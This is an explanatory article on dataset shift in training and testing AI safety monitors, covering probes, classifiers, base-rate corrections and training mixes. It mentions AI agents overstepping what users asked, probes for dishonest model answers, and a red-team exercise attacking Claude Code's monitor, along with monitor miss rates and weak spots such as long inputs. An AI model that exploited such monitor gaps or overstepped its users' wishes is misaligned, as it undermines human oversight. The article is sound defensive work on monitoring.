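# Why training data can differ from test data, and how to build training sets for a deployed monitor

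## Monitors, datasets and distributions

A monitor is a model that scores the exchanges of another AI system and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models run monitors to catch users who seek help with weapons or computer intrusion, and AI agents that take damaging actions nobody asked for. Developers train many monitors on labelled examples, and the standard theory of machine learning assumes that those examples come from the same source as the cases the model will later score. This is rarely true for monitors, because real harmful exchanges are scarce, so developers write or generate many of their examples, and because users keep changing what they ask. Statisticians call this mismatch dataset shift. Its harm, and what a developer can do about it when building a training set, depend on which part of the data has changed.

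### Three forms of monitor

The monitored model is the AI system that a monitor checks. An exchange is usually a user's message and the model's reply, but some monitors check only the message, and others check a single action by an agent.

The quickest way to build a monitor is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions along with the exchange, and read the verdict from its answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a fixed prompt template, the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and decides whether to block the action before it runs. OpenAI reviews the sessions of its internal coding agents with a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding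 agents for risky conduct*. A model can also monitor itself. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude receives a short extra instruction after each reply to assess the safety of the conversation.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled exchanges to score them for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small Claude Haiku models on synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ran a system that includes such classifiers on Anthropic's production traffic.

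A probe is a much smaller monitor, a classifier trained on a language model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the tokens and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has since put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. A probe adds little cost because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, whereas reading every exchange with a second language model of similar capability could double the cost of the service.

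Developers often combine different forms of monitor. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide cases where its score was very high or very low, and sent the rest, about 8% in one configuration, to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Training, development and test sets

The training set is the labelled data a monitor learns from. The development set, also called the validation set, is labelled data the developer uses to choose settings such as the threshold. The test set is labelled data the developer holds back to estimate how well the finished monitor will perform. Deployment traffic is the unlabelled exchanges the monitor processes after deployment.

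At a minimum, keeping the sets separate means that no example appears in more than one. Kramár and colleagues also varied the kinds of data in each set. They trained their probes on five kinds, chose thresholds on two of those five, and tested on nine. The four kinds that appear only in the test set include long prompts and existing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

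A prompted monitor may have no training set, since nobody adjusts the model's weights for the task. But its developer still rewrites the prompt after looking at the monitor's mistakes, so the examples that exposed those mistakes serve as a development set. It's easy to reuse such examples as test data. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its Claude Code monitor on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, then measured the monitor's misses on the same 52 cases. The published miss rate may therefore be slightly too low.

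In a later exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor with synthetic misbehaviour, gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and held back a separate set for testing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the revised monitor caught about half of the held-back attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic never had access to the held-back attacks, so tuning to those particular examples can't explain the gain.

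### Four ways in which the data can change

Write x for an exchange and y for its label, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. The distribution p(x, y) is the probability that an item drawn at random from a body of data is exchange x with label y. A training set has one such distribution and deployment traffic has another. Either can be factored in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

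In the first factoring, p(x) is how common each exchange is, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given the exchange. In the second, p(y) is the share of harmful and harmless cases, and p(x | y) is the distribution of exchanges within each class. Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors between training and deployment.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels for any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, but production traffic also contains very long ones. A request for attack code is as harmful on page 90 of a document as it is alone, but several standard probe designs performed poorly on the longer inputs.

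**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a developer gathers 5,000 real harmful exchanges and adds 5,000 harmless ones drawn at random from traffic. Each class has the same distribution as in deployment, but half of the training exchanges are harmful, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 in deployment.

Label shift changes p(y | x) for exchanges whose text leaves the label in doubt. Such exchanges are common in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an exchange is harmful change by the same factor as the overall odds of harm. Moving from a balanced training set to deployment traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000 divides the odds by 9,999. An exchange that is 99% likely to be harmful in the training mix is then about 1% likely to be harmful in deployment. A developer who knows the share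 of harmful exchanges in both settings can correct for this by recalculating the probabilities or moving the threshold.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct label. Users of Claude Code can tell its monitor which code repositories and cloud services their organisation trusts. When a company adds a repository to that list, the same command to send code there goes from dangerous to harmless. Whether this counts as concept shift depends on what x includes. Anthropic later had the monitor check whether the destination of such a command is public, private or trusted. Once x includes that information, the command before the change and the command after it are different inputs, and each can keep its label.

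The fourth case is a change in p(x | y), which happens when developers invent their harmful examples. Even if the share of harmful cases is right and every label is correct, the invented examples don't look like the harmful exchanges that real users and agents produce. Anthropic's tests of the Claude Code monitor give a rough idea of how large the gap could be. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of a system, and 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. The invention of the examples can't account for the whole difference, because the two sets also contain different kinds of misbehaviour, and the 17% represents only about nine misses. Anthropic similarly warns that the revised monitor's 7% miss rate on the attacks in the Apollo exercise is not its miss rate on real traffic.

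These cases overlap because both factorings describe the same distribution. A change in p(x | y) normally changes p(x) too, and if the text of every exchange fully determined its label, label shift would be a special case of covariate shift. The separate names are useful because the remedies differ. For example, more varied inputs help with covariate shift but don't correct outdated labels.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

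A monitor gives each exchange a score s(x) and flags it if s(x) is above the threshold. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, and the remainder is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

The Claude Code monitor shows the same trade-off between its two stages. The first is a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. The second stage uses written reasoning to re-check whatever the first flagged. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

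Recall is hard to measure because somebody has to know which exchanges are harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, but they used a stronger prompted classifier to decide which conversations counted as harmful. The 78% therefore leaves out any harm that the stronger classifier missed.

Neither rate depends on how common harm is. Precision does: it is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, which is roughly what a human reviewer working through the alarms cares about. Write b for the base rate (the share of deployment traffic that is harmful), r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

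precision = b r / (b r + (1 − b) f)

If a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful, the base rate is 0.01%. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch 90 of the harmful exchanges, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alarms would be real, so precision would be about 8%. On a test set that is half harmful, the same monitor with the same threshold would have a precision of about 99.9%, assuming its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

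| | One day of traffic | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless exchanges | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Harmless and flagged | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Precision | about 8% | 99.9% |

The monitor is identical across the columns. For even half of its alarms to be real in deployment, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, an eleventh of its current value, without losing any recall. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the monitor labels 99.9% of the day's traffic correctly, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

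Published tests can have this problem. Anthropic reported that its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of the harmful queries in a synthetic test, with no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all queries correctly. If misses were the only errors, nearly three quarters of the test queries were harmful. Anthropic notes that conversations about nuclear matters are rare in practice, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier would raise over millions of ordinary exchanges.

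Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors. But a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless in deployment. A monitor that scores 1% of harmless exchanges above every harmful one and ranks all the others perfectly has an AUROC of 0.99. In the service with a million exchanges a day, it would have to flag 9,999 harmless exchanges before it reached the first harmful one, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% its recall would be zero.

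A monitor's false positive rate also depends on which harmless exchanges it receives. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Suppose the monitor in the running example has its 0.1% rate on ordinary traffic but flags 26% of advanced chemistry questions. If covariate shift only among harmless users brought such questions to 1% of harmless traffic, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 a day to about 3,600, and precision would fall from 8% to about 2.4%.

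An operator can measure the flag rate, the share of all exchanges that the monitor flags, on live traffic without any labels. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in shadow deployment, which means running a monitor on live traffic without letting it act. Anthropic's shorter account of the same system describes the 0.05% as the rate of refusals on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly equal when harm is rare, because almost all the traffic is harmless. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the monitor would flag 500 exchanges a day on the service with a million daily exchanges. Even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the other 400 flags would be false alarms.

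## Why training and test sets are assembled differently

Developers use a training set to train a model and a test set to estimate how well the finished model will perform in deployment. The data that improves a model most may not give the best estimate, so the two sets need not look alike. Developers should therefore judge a training set by how well the resulting monitor performs rather than by how closely the set resembles deployment traffic.

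Among other things, a model learns from its training set how common harm is. The developer can therefore freely choose the mix of harmful and harmless examples only if the scores or the threshold are later corrected for label shift.

If a developer picks test exchanges at random from deployment traffic and keeps them out of training and tuning, the error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the error rate in service, whatever went into the training set. Random traffic contains too little harm to measure recall, though, so the developer usually has to collect harmful test cases separately and combine the results using the base rate. The developer therefore needs to know how the test set relates to deployment traffic, but the two don't need to have the same proportions.

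The claim most open to dispute is that the best data for improving a model can differ from the best data for measuring it. Practical obstacles, such as a shortage of real examples, explain why developers often have to train on data that doesn't match the test set, but they don't show that mismatched data can be better. Showing that requires a comparison with training on plenty of matched data.

### Ng's image example

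Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, gives the example of an app that recognises cats in users' photographs. The developer has 10,000 pictures that users uploaded from their phones, many of them blurry or badly framed, and 200,000 more polished pictures from web pages. Ng recommends putting all the web pictures and half of the app pictures into the training set, and building the development and test sets from the remaining app pictures. The more obvious approach would be to shuffle all 210,000 together and take 2,500 at random for each of those two sets.

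| | Random shuffle | Ng's split |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | about 195,200 web, 9,800 app | 200,000 web, 5,000 app |
| Development set | about 2,381 web, 119 app | 2,500 app |
| Test set | about 2,381 web, 119 app | 2,500 app |

The shuffle gives all three sets the same distribution, but that distribution doesn't match the pictures users upload, so it can lead the developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose classifier A gets 2% of web pictures and 20% of app pictures wrong, while classifier B gets 4% and 10% wrong. On the shuffled development set, A's error rate is about 2.9% and B's is about 4.3%, so the developer would choose A, which makes twice as many mistakes on the pictures users upload. Scoring the 119 app pictures separately would help, but the margin of error on B's 10% would be about five percentage points either way, compared with about one point for 2,500 app pictures.

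Ng's split has two drawbacks. The training set loses almost half of its app pictures, which are the most relevant. A gap between training error and development error also becomes harder to interpret, because it could come from overfitting or from the difference between web and app pictures. Ng still expects the split to give better performance over the long term.

The trade-off is harsher for monitors. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping for its Claude Code monitor. Reserving half for testing would have put 26 in the test set, and a monitor with a 17% miss rate would miss only four or five of them.

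### Reasons for the difference

A developer has no deployment traffic before launch and has to build every set from substitutes, such as exchanges from an earlier product. Once the service is running, it makes sense to put real exchanges in the development and test sets first, because a few thousand can make a useful test set, while training usually takes many more. In another of Ng's examples, the maker of a voice-controlled car mirror has 500,000 recordings from other speech products and 20,000 from the mirror. Ng would train on all 500,000 and keep at least half of the mirror recordings for development and testing.

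Harmful exchanges are also rare. In the service with a million exchanges a day, a random sample of 10,000 contains one harmful exchange on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. To find 1,000 harmful exchanges this way, reviewers would have to read about 10 million exchanges, or ten days of traffic. At a minute each, that would take more than 160,000 hours. Developers therefore search for harmful exchanges or write them, so the training set is no longer a random sample.

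Labels near the boundary between harmful and harmless can also be more useful than others. Suppose harm depended on a single number between 0 and 1, such as how much practical detail a reply contains, and everything above an unknown cutoff was harmful. If exchanges were spread evenly over the range, a developer would need roughly 1,000 random labels to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. Repeatedly labelling the midpoint of the interval that still contains the cutoff would take only ten. The reduction is much smaller in practice, because real exchanges don't lie on one scale and reviewers disagree most about borderline cases.

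Data from other sources can also help. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when adding such data makes error fall at a faster rate than either source would achieve alone. In their mathematical model, both sources must follow the same labelling rule, and the extra data must be rich in features that the target data rarely contains. The rate doesn't improve if there is too little extra data, and if there is too much, the target data stops contributing to the rate.

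Wu and colleagues then trained a small language model on text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and extra text from six other sources. When the extra text grew 5.7-fold for every fourfold increase in StackExchange text, the model's error on StackExchange fell faster than with either source alone. Growing the extra text 2.8-fold or 11-fold did not noticeably improve the rate. The experiment supports the claim that the amount matters but doesn't confirm the theory's figure for the right amount, because the theory requires the extra data to grow more slowly than the target data.

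Using the same labelling rule for training and test data is harder with harm than with cats, since a cat on a web page is still a cat in the app. Another company may have labelled its exchanges under a different policy on, say, security research, and training on them would then teach the monitor the wrong rule for some inputs.

Training sets may leave out data that takes too much compute to process in bulk, such as very long inputs. This is one reason to train a probe on short prompts, as Kramár and colleagues did. The same budget may still cover a few hundred long inputs for a test set, so the two sets can contain different data.

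Privacy and consent also keep some exchanges out of the training set. A business customer's contract may forbid the provider to train on the customer's traffic, and the provider may then pay contractors to write similar exchanges. The provider may still be allowed to run the monitor on the real traffic and count the flags without storing any text. It can then learn how many of those exchanges the monitor flags, even though it can't train on them.

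### Theory for and against matching

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of deployment traffic, and let R(f) with the appropriate subscript be the error rate of a model f on each. Classical learning theory limits how far a model's error on its training examples can differ from R_P(f), and the limit tightens as the number of examples grows. The error rate in service is

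R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

More training examples from P don't necessarily shrink the term in brackets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that low error on the training distribution doesn't imply low error on a new distribution without some assumption about how the two are related.

The bracketed term is at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of labelled exchanges. This bound is nearly useless for monitors. If half the training set is harmful but only 0.01% of traffic is, the distance is 0.4999 even if each class looks exactly the same in both. The bound therefore allows a monitor with 1% error on the training distribution to have almost 51% error in deployment. More generally, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) write in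 *Beyond Discrepancy* that theory based on the discrepancy between two distributions rarely guarantees high accuracy on the target. Other researchers obtain guarantees by letting the model decline to answer. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Patel, Klivans and colleagues (2026) compare learners that can reject an entire test set with learners that can reject only individual inputs.

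These are good reasons to want matched data if the developer has to predict performance from the training set, but they don't show that matched data produces the best model. *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (González, 2015) argues that matching makes performance more predictable in theory but not necessarily better. A developer who has a sound test set from deployment can measure performance directly instead of predicting it from the training set.

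González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that a mismatch can lower test error, whatever function is being learned. In the simulations, which González describes in his thesis, he paired 31 distributions over the interval from −1 to 1, using one of each pair for training and the other for testing, and averaged over many randomly generated target functions. With the test distribution fixed, mismatched training data gave lower test error than matched data in more than half of the runs for 14% of the pairings in classification and 21% in regression.

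The gain can be tiny. In his worked example, the test inputs cluster around zero, while the best training inputs are spread almost evenly over the interval. This mismatch reduces the average squared error from 1.0440 to 1.0429 times the noise variance. No model could get below 1, so this removes about 2.5% of the avoidable error. Spreading the inputs helps for much the same reason that two measurements far apart determine the slope of a line more precisely than two close together.

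Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, found larger gains when the test consists of several separate kinds of case. They imagine a student with 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The error rate on each topic is inversely proportional to the hours spent on it, so if the student spends a share q on European history, the overall error rate is

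L(q) = 0.9 / (100q) + 0.1 / (100(1 − q))

Studying in the exam's proportions gives an error rate of 2%. The lowest rate is 1.6%, at q = 75%, because extra hours help more on the less-studied topic. If error instead falls in proportion to 1/n^α, where n is the number of hours or examples, the best share for a topic is proportional to p^(1/(1+α)), where p is its share of the exam.

Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges a day in the running example concern cyberattacks and 10 concern biological weapons, and the monitor learns to detect both kinds at the same rate. If α is 1, a quarter of the harmful training examples should be about biological weapons. If missing a biological weapons exchange were nine times as bad as missing a cyberattack exchange, the two kinds would carry equal weight and the best split would be even.

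Medvedev and colleagues also prove that with three or more unrelated kinds of case, some mismatched training mix beats the matched one for almost every set of test proportions, unless training has no effect on error. The gain may be too small to be worth pursuing, but in one experiment it was substantial. They trained a small language model to apply long chains of functions drawn from a pool of 100,000, some far more common than others. Replacing 30% of the training data with single functions drawn evenly from the pool cut the data needed to reach a given error rate by a factor of about 2.5. To use these results, a developer must know the kinds of case and at least roughly how common each is. Most of the analysis also assumes that learning one kind doesn't help with another, although the same rule holds in one standard model where it does.

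The best mix can also depend on the size of the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) studied a method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and resembles very wide neural networks. The paper calculated which handwritten 8s and 9s to sample more often for a training set of only 30 images, when every test image is equally likely. The best ones were typical digits near the centre of each class, contrary to the advice to concentrate on the boundary. Sampling optimised for a small training set could do worse than ordinary sampling once there was more data. The calculation requires the exact test distribution, which a monitor's developer doesn't have.

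*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that mismatched training data can give better results than matched data even with the best learning algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. In the paper's example, a secret key determines the labels of all 2^n possible inputs, and the labels of n special inputs spell out the key. Random training inputs almost never include the special ones, and the other labels don't help an efficient algorithm find the key. Training on the special inputs reveals the key immediately. The example is artificial, and with unlimited computing time the matched data would be enough.

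*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived case. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the values at a hidden subset of positions. If the subset has at least two positions and every value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no single value is correlated with the label, and finding the subset is believed to be very hard when some labels are wrong. If each value in the training inputs is instead +1 90% of the time and the subset has three positions, the product of the label and a value in the subset averages 0.64, compared with 0.41 for a value outside it. The learner can use this difference to find the subset, and then use the subset to predict labels for the unbiased inputs.

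*Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) confirms that biased inputs make the same kind of problem easy for a simple transformer. But it also finds that a larger shift always makes training worse when the model learns through a chain of intermediate steps. Whether a mismatch helps therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

All the results in favour of a mismatch assume that the correct labels stay fixed and that the developer knows a good deal about the test distribution. They don't cover invented harmful examples that look unlike real ones, or labels that follow a different policy. *Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) relaxes the second assumption by choosing training data that does well on average over a family of test distributions. For a monitor, the theory implies that matching the test distribution isn't necessarily best, but it doesn't determine which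 training mix is, so a developer still has to train on several mixes and compare the resulting monitors on development data that represents deployment.

### Deliberate, forced and accidental mismatch

A mismatch is deliberate when a developer chooses it to get a better or cheaper monitor. Suppose reviewers have found all 100 harmful exchanges in one day of traffic, and the developer trains on these and on one in every 1,000 harmless ones. The developer leaves out the remaining harmless exchanges, nearly 999,000 of them, because they would add a lot of computation and mostly repeat what the sample already contains. The developer also knows how to correct for the resulting label shift, by dividing the monitor's odds of harm by 1,000.

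A forced mismatch comes from an outside constraint. If a third of a service's traffic belongs to business customers who don't allow training on it, the training set may contain only consumer conversations. The developer has no reason to expect this mismatch to improve the monitor. If some material appears only in business conversations, giving some consumer examples more weight won't fix the problem, because the training set has no examples of that material. The developer can look for substitutes and try to measure the damage, but any correction depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the missing traffic.

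With an accidental mismatch, the developer doesn't know that the distributions differ. There is little reason to expect such a mismatch to help, because matched data usually worked better in González's simulations. For example, a team might train a new monitor on exchanges that human reviewers have already labelled. The exchanges are real and the labels may be perfect, but the reviewers saw only what the old monitor flagged. If the old monitor was the one in the running example, each day's data contains 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 false alarms. It lacks the 10 harmful exchanges that the monitor missed and almost all ordinary harmless traffic. The team planned no correction because it never deliberately chose this selection rule. Once the team notices, it can easily add a random sample of unflagged exchanges to represent ordinary traffic. Finding the missed harmful exchanges is much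 harder, because only about one in 100,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful.

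## Choosing the share of harmful examples

A training set that copied the traffic in the running example would contain 9,999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Developers usually make the harmful share much larger, often half, deliberately creating label shift. The effect on the monitor's scores is easy to undo if nothing else about the data changed. It is harder to tell whether the larger share gives a better monitor, which depends mostly on how many harmful examples the developer has and how much extra harmless ones cost.

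### Converting scores to a new base rate

Write t for the share of harmful examples in the training set and, as before, b for the base rate. For any exchange x, Bayes' rule gives

odds that x is harmful = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × [p(y = 1) / p(y = 0)]

The first bracket is how much more common x is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. If each class looks the same in training and deployment, this ratio is the same too, and only the second bracket, the prior odds, differs. Dividing the deployment equation by the training equation cancels the ratio:

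deployment odds = training odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)]

With equal classes in training and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this divides the odds by 9,999, which is why a score of 0.99 comes to mean only about 1%. Other scores convert in the same way:

| Score after training on equal classes | Probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
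| 0.9999 | 50% |
| 0.99999 | 91% |

Three papers from 2001 and 2002 are the usual references for this correction, though it is older. King and Zeng (2001) trace it to epidemiologists and econometricians of the 1970s. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, they wanted to predict wars from data in which almost every pair of countries is at peace. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and a constant to get the log of the odds, so the correction only requires subtracting a number from the constant. If the training set has equal classes and the base rate in deployment is 1 in 10,000, that number is ln(9,999), or about 9.2. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class formula for any pair of base rates. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave a version for any number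 of classes, which they described as already well known.

All three assume that p(x | y) stays the same, which in practice means that the developer picked examples by label alone. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the whole US population. The patients differ from the healthy subjects in having cancer, but also in having sought care and found the right specialist. A monitor's developer makes the same mistake by taking harmful exchanges from user reports and harmless ones from random traffic, since users report only what they notice. Invented harmful examples also break the assumption, usually more severely.

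The formula also requires the score to be an accurate probability for the training mix, which is hard to achieve near the top of the scale. In the table, scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to probabilities of 9% and 50% in deployment. To check directly that 0.9999 is accurate, a developer would need roughly 10,000 examples with that score, about one of which should be harmless. A corrected probability from a monitor trained on a few thousand examples is therefore a rough guide at best.

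If the developer doesn't know the base rate, they can estimate it from unlabelled deployment data using a method that Saerens and colleagues proposed. The method corrects every score using a first guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of examples from each class and applied it to artificial test sets in which the true share of one class was 10%. The average estimate was 14.7%. Correcting the scores with the estimated share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true share.

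An error of a few percentage points matters little when the base rate is 10%, but it is hundreds of times larger than a base rate of 0.01%. The older method that Saerens and colleagues compared with theirs estimates the base rate from the flag rate, and at low base rates a small error in the assumed false positive rate can ruin the estimate. The monitor in the running example has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, so it flags about 0.109% of traffic. A developer who believed the false positive rate was 0.09% would infer a base rate of 0.021%, about twice the true 0.01%, and one who believed it was 0.11% would infer a base rate below zero.

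### What the correction leaves alone

A wrong base rate doesn't change how the monitor ranks exchanges. The correction multiplies the odds that each exchange is harmful by the same positive number, so the order of the exchanges stays the same. AUROC and recall at any given false positive rate therefore don't change.

Only the meaning of the threshold changes. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scale flags every exchange whose real chance of being harmful is above 0.01%. An operator who wants to flag only exchanges that are more likely harmful than not has to raise the threshold to 0.9999. Elkan proved that changing the training mix can have the same effect as moving the threshold. If a developer wants to flag everything with at least a 1% chance of harm but the software always uses a threshold of 0.5, keeping only one in 99 of the harmless training examples will, in theory, produce the same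 decisions.

If this were the harmful share's only effect, every share would give an equally good monitor, because developers can set the threshold on labelled data whatever the scores mean (a later section covers how). Any advantage of one share over another must come from what the monitor learns from a limited number of examples.

### Resampling and class weights

A developer can change the share by undersampling, which discards harmless examples, or by oversampling, which repeats harmful ones. Class weighting leaves the examples alone and changes how much each one counts in the loss, the total error that training tries to reduce:

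total loss = w₁ × (sum of losses on harmful examples) + w₀ × (sum of losses on harmless examples)

Repeating every harmful example ten times gives the same total loss as setting w₁ to 10 and w₀ to 1. The two methods can still behave differently in training, because most neural networks learn from small batches. When harmful examples are few and heavily weighted, most batches contain none, and an occasional batch contains one with a very large influence. Oversampling spreads the same influence more evenly across batches, but processing the copies takes extra compute. Undersampling takes the least compute, but it is the only one of these methods that discards information.

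The base-rate correction has to use the effective share of harmful examples, which is their share after weighting. With n₁ harmful examples of weight w₁ and n₀ harmless examples of weight w₀, the prior odds in training are (w₁n₁) / (w₀n₀). Suppose a developer trains on 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless examples but gives the two classes equal total weight. The monitor's scores then behave as if half the examples were harmful, and correcting for the raw counts would leave the odds 1,000 times too high.

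Weights can also do the reverse and make a balanced sample count like the population, as King and Zeng describe. In the running example, each harmless exchange would count 9,999 times as much as each harmful one. Weighting is less efficient than correcting the constant when the model has the right form, but it works better in large samples when the form is wrong. King and Zeng preferred weighting in most cases for that reason, once they had fixed two statistical problems with it.

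### How many harmless examples to use

Elkan thought the mix of classes in the training set hardly mattered. His argument is simplest for a Bayesian classifier, which builds a separate model of each class and combines them with the class frequencies. Changing the mix changes only the frequencies, which the developer can correct afterwards. He showed that the mix also has little effect on how decision trees grow. Pruning, which cuts a tree back to avoid overfitting, is an exception. When one class is rare, a common algorithm often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns everything to the other class. He advised training on the data as given, avoiding that kind of pruning and choosing the threshold afterwards.

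King and Zeng wanted to reduce the cost of collecting data. Their dataset had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war, and they argued that a researcher could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful ones with little effect on the conclusions. In logistic regression, an observation with predicted probability π contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 50% and about 0.001 when π is 0.1%. Most peaceful pairs have very low predicted probabilities, so they add little information. King and Zeng recommend collecting equal numbers of rare and common cases when both are equally easy to collect, and rarely more than two to five times as many common cases as rare ones when the common cases cost something. If the common cases are free, they recommend taking all of them.

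A very lopsided sample also biases logistic regression towards underestimating the rare class. For a simplified model, King and Zeng put the error in the constant at roughly

(π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

where n is the number of examples and π̄ the average probability of the rare class. When that class is very rare, this is about −1 divided by twice the number of rare examples. Ten harmful examples would make the odds about 5% too low, and 100 would make them 0.5% too low. This is a weak argument for balancing a monitor's training set, since adding harmless examples barely changes the error once they are the large majority.

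For probes, the most direct evidence comes from Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained several kinds of probe to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The number of positives (spam or dishonest answers) ranged from one to about 150. They compared balanced training sets, with as many negatives as positives, to sets with all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They also tested the spam probes on text messages, which were not in the training data. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives instead of a balanced set, for the five best probes.

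| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives clearly helped on the kind of data the probes had trained on. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUROC nearly vanished, although recall on the honesty data still rose by about four percentage points. The extra negatives lowered recall on text messages in both ranges, possibly because the probes learned in more detail what ordinary email looks like, which helps little with text messages.

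Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their linear probes, and those based on sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many separate features), with class weights that gave positives and negatives equal total weight. They found that this worked better than changing how often each class was sampled. For those probes, the effective harmful share was therefore one half in both conditions, so the improvement came from the greater number and variety of negatives and isn't evidence for a small harmful share. The results are also consistent with King and Zeng's advice about equal numbers, because that advice is for a fixed budget and the balanced sets here were much smaller.

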